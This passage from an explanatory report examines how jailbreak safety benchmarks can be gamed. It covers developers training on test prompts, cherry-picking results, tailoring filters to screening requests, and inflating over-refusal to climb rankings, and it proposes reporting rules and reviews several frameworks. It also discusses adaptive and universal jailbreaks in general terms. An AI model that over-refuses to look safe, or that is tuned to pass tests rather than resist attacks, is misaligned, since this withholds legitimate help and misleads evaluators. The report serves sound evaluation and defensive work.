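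New attack methods are harder to prepare for, but only for a while. Jailbreak Foundry's code is public, so a developer can also use it to turn a new paper into training data in about half an hour. Self-updating filters like the one in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* could shorten the delay further. Closing known weaknesses quickly is good for users, but a low ASR on recent methods would then partly measure how fast the developer responds to publications.

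An evaluator can reduce this problem by testing a model only on methods that appeared after its developer finished it. This is easiest with open-weight models, whose downloaded copies don't change. The developer of a hosted product can update its filters the day after a paper comes out, so the evaluator would have to run the attack before publication or save it for a private set. Even then, a new method may combine old ones that the model has already learned to resist.

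## Reporting rules that are harder to optimize against

New attacks make a jailbreak score harder to inflate, but the developer usually still decides which details to publish with the score. Someone who reads only that a model's attack success rate (ASR) is "below 1%" doesn't know whether the developer trained on the attacks, how many tries the attacker had, or how many other tests the developer ran. Reporting rules can require developers to disclose these facts, which makes an inflated score easier to recognize but doesn't stop anyone from optimizing for it.

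### Seven rules

| Rule | Misleading score it prevents | How a developer could still game it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare any overlap between test and training data | A low ASR on attacks the model trained on | Avoid the test prompts but train on close copies | Searching the training data and revealing something about it |
| Name the tests before running them, and report every result | The best of several results, presented as the only one | Run tests privately first, then name those the model passes | Publishing and explaining results from faulty tests |
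| State the number of attempts and the attacker's access | A single-try ASR, presented as resistance to persistent attackers | Allow thousands of attempts with a weak attack | Very little, since the tester already knows both |
| Report an adaptive test beside every fixed attack set | A low ASR on old attacks, when new ones would succeed | Use an unskilled or badly designed attacker | Expert time and computing power |
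| Report margins of error and over-refusal | A lucky result from a small test, or a low ASR from refusing almost everything | Measure over-refusal on harmless requests that look nothing like attacks | More prompts and expert labels |
| Let an outside body choose the attacks and publish the results | A test that the developer chose because its model does well on it | Hire the most lenient evaluator | Fees, access for outsiders, and delays before release |
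| Decide in advance when to retire a test | A near-perfect score on a test that no longer separates models | Set the condition so that a test retires before the model does badly | Breaks in the record of progress |

The value of a declaration about overlap depends on its wording. A developer that trained on thousands of prompts from a benchmark's public generator could truthfully state that it had never used the benchmark itself. A better form would have separate questions about the test prompts, paraphrases of them, other prompts from the same source, and other attacks of the same classes. OpenAI made this kind of disclosure when it stated that two of its prompt injection tests were splits of its training data. Most developers should answer "yes" about attack classes, because they ought to train against known ones. Readers therefore need results on unfamiliar attacks as well.

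Naming tests in advance works only if the developer doesn't already know the results. Otherwise it could run 20 tests privately and name the seven where its model did best. To prevent this, the developer could register its tests with an outside body before it finishes training the model.

An adaptive test needs a check on the attacker, since most of the image defenses that failed in 2020 had passed adaptive tests run by their own inventors. The tester could run the same attacker, with the same budget, on an older model with known weaknesses. If the attacker succeeds on 90% of requests to the old model and 10% to the new one, the low rate is evidence that the new model is harder to attack. If it succeeds on only 12% of requests to the old model, the attacker is probably too weak for the test to be useful.

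Publishing a second number doesn't remove the incentive to optimize for the first. Scale AI reports over-refusal for every model on its FORTRESS leaderboard, but ranks the models by risk score alone and puts over-refusal in parentheses. A developer can therefore still move up the ranking by making its model refuse more requests. A cap on over-refusal would limit this, for example by excluding from the ranking any model that refuses more than 5% of harmless requests. Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores together with capability scores, because a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe".

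Outside publication is most useful to customers if the evaluator names the models. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* covered products from leading vendors but didn't identify them, so nobody could use the results to choose a product. The evaluator's finances matter too. Gray Swan (2026) says it has a published policy against conflicts of interest for its public evaluations. Such a policy is easier to check than a general promise of independence, but AI labs are still Gray Swan's customers.

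Maintainers should retire a test once it can no longer detect progress. On a set of 400 prompts, an ASR of 1% means four successes and an ASR of 0.5% means two. A tester would need about 4,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual 5% significance level. Maintainers could retire a test when models from three different developers score below 2%. Then no developer could drop the test just because its own model had started to do badly. Old results can stay online, as they have on Scale AI's jailbreak leaderboard, which is marked "Deprecated".

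### A sample report

Suppose a developer announces that its model, the invented Alder 2, has an ASR below 1% on a public jailbreak benchmark. Under the seven rules, its report might look like this, with 95% intervals in parentheses:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product tested | Chat service with its filters on, at default settings |
| Tests | Five, registered before training ended; all reported below |
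| Overlap | 300 of the 400 public prompts come from a source also used in training; training also covered most known attack classes |
| 1. Public attack set, one attempt each | 3 of 400 succeeded: 0.75% (0.3–2.2%). From the shared source, 0 of 300; from other sources, 3 of 100 |
| 2. Outside evaluator's private attack set, one attempt each | 24 of 400 succeeded: 6% (4–9%) |
| 3. Outside evaluator's adaptive attack, with access to replies only | After one attempt, 2 of 100 requests; within 50 attempts, 38 of 100 (29–48%) |
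| Same adaptive attacker on an older open-weight model | 91 of 100 requests within 50 attempts |
| 4. Harmless requests in plain wording | 6 of 200 refused: 3% (1–6%) |
| 5. Harmless requests written like jailbreaks | 96 of 200 refused: 48% (41–55%) |
| Judge | Experts confirmed every success and found no missed ones in 200 other responses |
| Retirement | Public set retires when models from three developers score below 2%; now met |

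The announcement is accurate, but the evidence for it is weak. The interval for the public set extends to 2.2%, so the true rate on similar prompts could be above 1%. By the rule of three, the judge could also have missed successes in up to 1.5% of the responses it marked as safe.

All three successes came from the quarter of the prompts whose source the developer hadn't used in training. If the source made no difference, this would happen only about 1.5% of the time. The unfamiliar prompts may just be harder, but the 6% ASR on the private set also suggests that the public figure makes the model look safer than it is.

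According to the full report, Alder 2 stops most attacks on the first attempt, but someone who can adapt and make 50 attempts gets help with about two requests in five. A customer who saw only the announcement might conclude that fewer than one attack in 100 gets through. Alder 2 is still much more robust than the older model, on which the same attacker succeeded 91% of the time. Some of its resistance probably comes from recognizing the style of jailbreaks, since it refuses nearly half of the harmless requests written that way.

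This could change the customer's decision. Alder 2 might suit a company whose employees log in under their own names and lose access after a few blocked requests. It would be a poor choice for an anonymous public service if a single harmful answer could do serious damage.

The developer could publish all of this and still put only the 0.75% in its press release. The rules should also specify which result to report first. The best choice is usually the adaptive ASR, with the number of attempts in the same sentence.

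### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published version 1.0 of its Minimal Standard in July 2026, together with its leaderboard. Both cover the same 67 jailbreak techniques: 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona, 17 changes to the text or its format, and 6 fixed follow-up messages. To meet the standard, a developer needs reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against these techniques. No known or easily found version of them should reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

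The AI Security Leaderboard deliberately sets a low bar, based entirely on defenses that other developers already use in their products (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Any model that fails therefore lacks protection its rivals have. A model can still pass without being secure. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

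FAR.AI follows several of the seven rules. It is an outside body that chooses the attacks, publishes results by name, and reports margins of error and its judge's error rates. However, its test contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused every question about chemistry would do well in that domain. The standard also excludes adaptive attacks and has no rule about declaring what a model trained on. FAR.AI intends to revise it as attacks and defenses change, but hasn't set a condition for retiring a version.

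To limit overfitting, FAR.AI reworded the public techniques and withheld some attacks. But Timm and colleagues also want developers to learn from the test, and suggest that their method could generate millions of prompts for improving safeguards.

A developer could cheat on the test because FAR.AI drops any attack that fails on more than half of the eight screening requests in a domain. A developer that knew all 40 screening requests could make its filters block five in each domain, however an attacker worded them. No attack could then succeed on more than three of the eight, so blocking 25 requests would leave the model with no recorded universal jailbreaks. There is no sign that anyone has done this, and FAR.AI could prevent it by using new requests in every round.

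### When a public minimum is a harmless target

A published minimum becomes a target as soon as developers want to meet it. This is harmless, and often useful, if the easiest way to meet it also makes the model harder to misuse.

Suppose a developer blocks the exact 1,000 random attacks used in one round of FAR.AI's test, and FAR.AI draws another 1,000 for the next from its more than 100 million combinations. The expected number of attacks that appear in both rounds is at most

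1,000 × 1,000 / 100,000,000 = 0.01

Memorizing the attacks would therefore be useless, and the developer would have to block the techniques themselves in almost any combination. Whether this helps against other attacks depends on how the developer blocks the techniques. In the bakery example, a filter that checks every reply for the lemon cake recipe would stop leaks through role-play and through many attacks nobody has invented yet. It might miss a recipe written in code, which is one reason Timm and colleagues recommend combining output filters with monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal signals.

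The developer could instead train a filter to recognize the wording of the 23 core strategies. The model might then meet the standard but fail against a strategy that isn't on the list. FAR.AI could detect this by withholding a few strategies in each round and scoring them separately. If a model had no universal jailbreaks from the published strategies but as many as before from the withheld ones, its developer would have fitted the safeguards to the published list.

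*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the AI products they buy to meet the minimum. This would make sense as a way to exclude the weakest models. It would do harm if officials treated a pass as proof of safety, because developers would then have less reason to pay for adaptive tests that might reveal further problems.

### The Frontier Model Forum's draft framework

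In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Business Standard reports that the framework ranks successful jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards to help organizations decide which weaknesses to fix first. Because it rates individual jailbreaks, not models or products, a good rating can't establish that a system is safe.

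Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing tools and models | Cyber capabilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
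| Ease of deployment | Needs guidance from a highly skilled person | A novice can use it to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The framework combines four scores into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood. Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the rating, since a jailbreak that offers nothing new adds little danger.

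The framework includes no test, so it doesn't directly address optimization against one. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Claude Opus 5.5, and the framework would make that statement easier to compare with a rival's if both companies used it to define "critical". Anthropic had published an early draft of its own severity framework when it restored access to Claude Fable 5 in July. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar but has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the Forum's.

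If customers or regulators started counting severe jailbreaks, the count could become a target too. A developer that searched less would find fewer jailbreaks to rate. It could also lower a jailbreak's rating by arguing that attackers already have tools nearly as good.

The count could fall even if nobody gamed it and the safeguards stayed the same, because the framework measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. A jailbreak that scores 2 today might score 0 in 2028 if unprotected models have caught up by then. The lower score would correctly reflect the smaller added danger, but it wouldn't mean the safeguard had become harder to break. Developers could avoid this confusion by publishing their ratings with the baseline and the hours spent searching.

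The Forum is taking comments on the framework until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on it in the meantime, so safety claims should not yet be based on the ratings.

### Guidance from governments and standards bodies

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. Developers should state what their safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute recommends that outside parties gather or assess some of the evidence and that developers consider publishing a redacted justification.

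These principles address overfitting only indirectly. Acceptable evidence includes tests on existing datasets as well as red-teaming, so a developer could cite a low ASR on a public attack set. But the developer would also have to connect that result to a requirement, such as preventing malicious cyberattacks, and specify which attackers it considered. Regular reassessment would help too, because the institute expects new jailbreaks to appear after release.

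The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The example estimates how much effort an attacker would need and connects that estimate to the decision to deploy. Blocking old prompts would do little to raise the estimate if testers were free to invent new attacks.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a draft of voluntary guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2), which covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. Its aims of validity, transparency and reproducibility fit several of the seven rules, but reproducibility can conflict with protection against overfitting, because developers can usually train on a jailbreak test that outsiders can repeat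 exactly.

NIST has a more direct remedy in another program, AITE, which began in July 2026 and tests models on data that developers can't see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that AITE will start with models that process both images and text. AITE doesn't test jailbreaks, but NIST could use the same arrangement for a jailbreak benchmark.

Other official guidance does not cover jailbreaks. In July, the international network NAAIMES (2026) published best practices for automated evaluations, but they exclude safeguard testing, red-teaming and the interpretation of results. ISO/IEC 42119-8, part of an international series of standards on testing AI, was still in development in 2025, so buyers should check whether ISO has published it before they write it into a contract.

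Among these proposals, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI, comes closest to a set of reporting rules. It recommends shared benchmarks, false-positive rates on harmless prompts, and standardized reports of how easily people can bypass a safeguard. Developers would also report separately on each major way they offer a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. Shared benchmarks would make companies easier to compare but would give them all the same target to optimize for, so the prompts would have to stay private or change often.

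### Objections from developers

Developers could limit the cost of following these rules by running a large fixed test and a small adaptive one. FAR.AI's standard leaves out adaptive tests because of their cost, but Timm and colleagues note that they are affordable for a handful of requests. With 50 independent requests, the adaptive ASR would have a margin of error of up to 14 points, which is too wide to rank similar models but narrow enough to distinguish 5% from 50%.

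Screening also reduces the number of trials that large fixed tests need. Running all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks on all 360 requests and four models would have taken 2.16 million trials. The first stage took 240,000, and only successful attacks moved on to further testing. Small developers might still struggle to pay for expert attackers and labels. One answer is to make the rules stricter for more dangerous models, as GovAI's report recommends for safeguards against biological misuse.

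Another objection is that a detailed report helps attackers. For example, FAR.AI's results show that the cheapest universal jailbreak it found, at an estimated $24, was one for getting Grok 4.5 to help with cyberattacks. But attackers could learn much the same by trying several models, and a report can give success rates without describing the attacks. FAR.AI redacted its public report and offers the full version to governments, developers and established security researchers.

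The objection is stronger when a report identifies a model's weakest area before the developer has had time to fix it. A short delay before publication would help, but the published ASR would then be out of date. The evaluator should retest the repaired product with new attacks, because the old ones would mainly show whether the developer had blocked them.

Developers can still largely follow progress after retiring a test if they run the old and new tests on the same models once, as OpenAI did when it replaced its standard test of disallowed content. Comparing different companies is harder because each would have to accept the same outside evaluator, attempt limits and definition of success, though they could do this without sharing any prompts.
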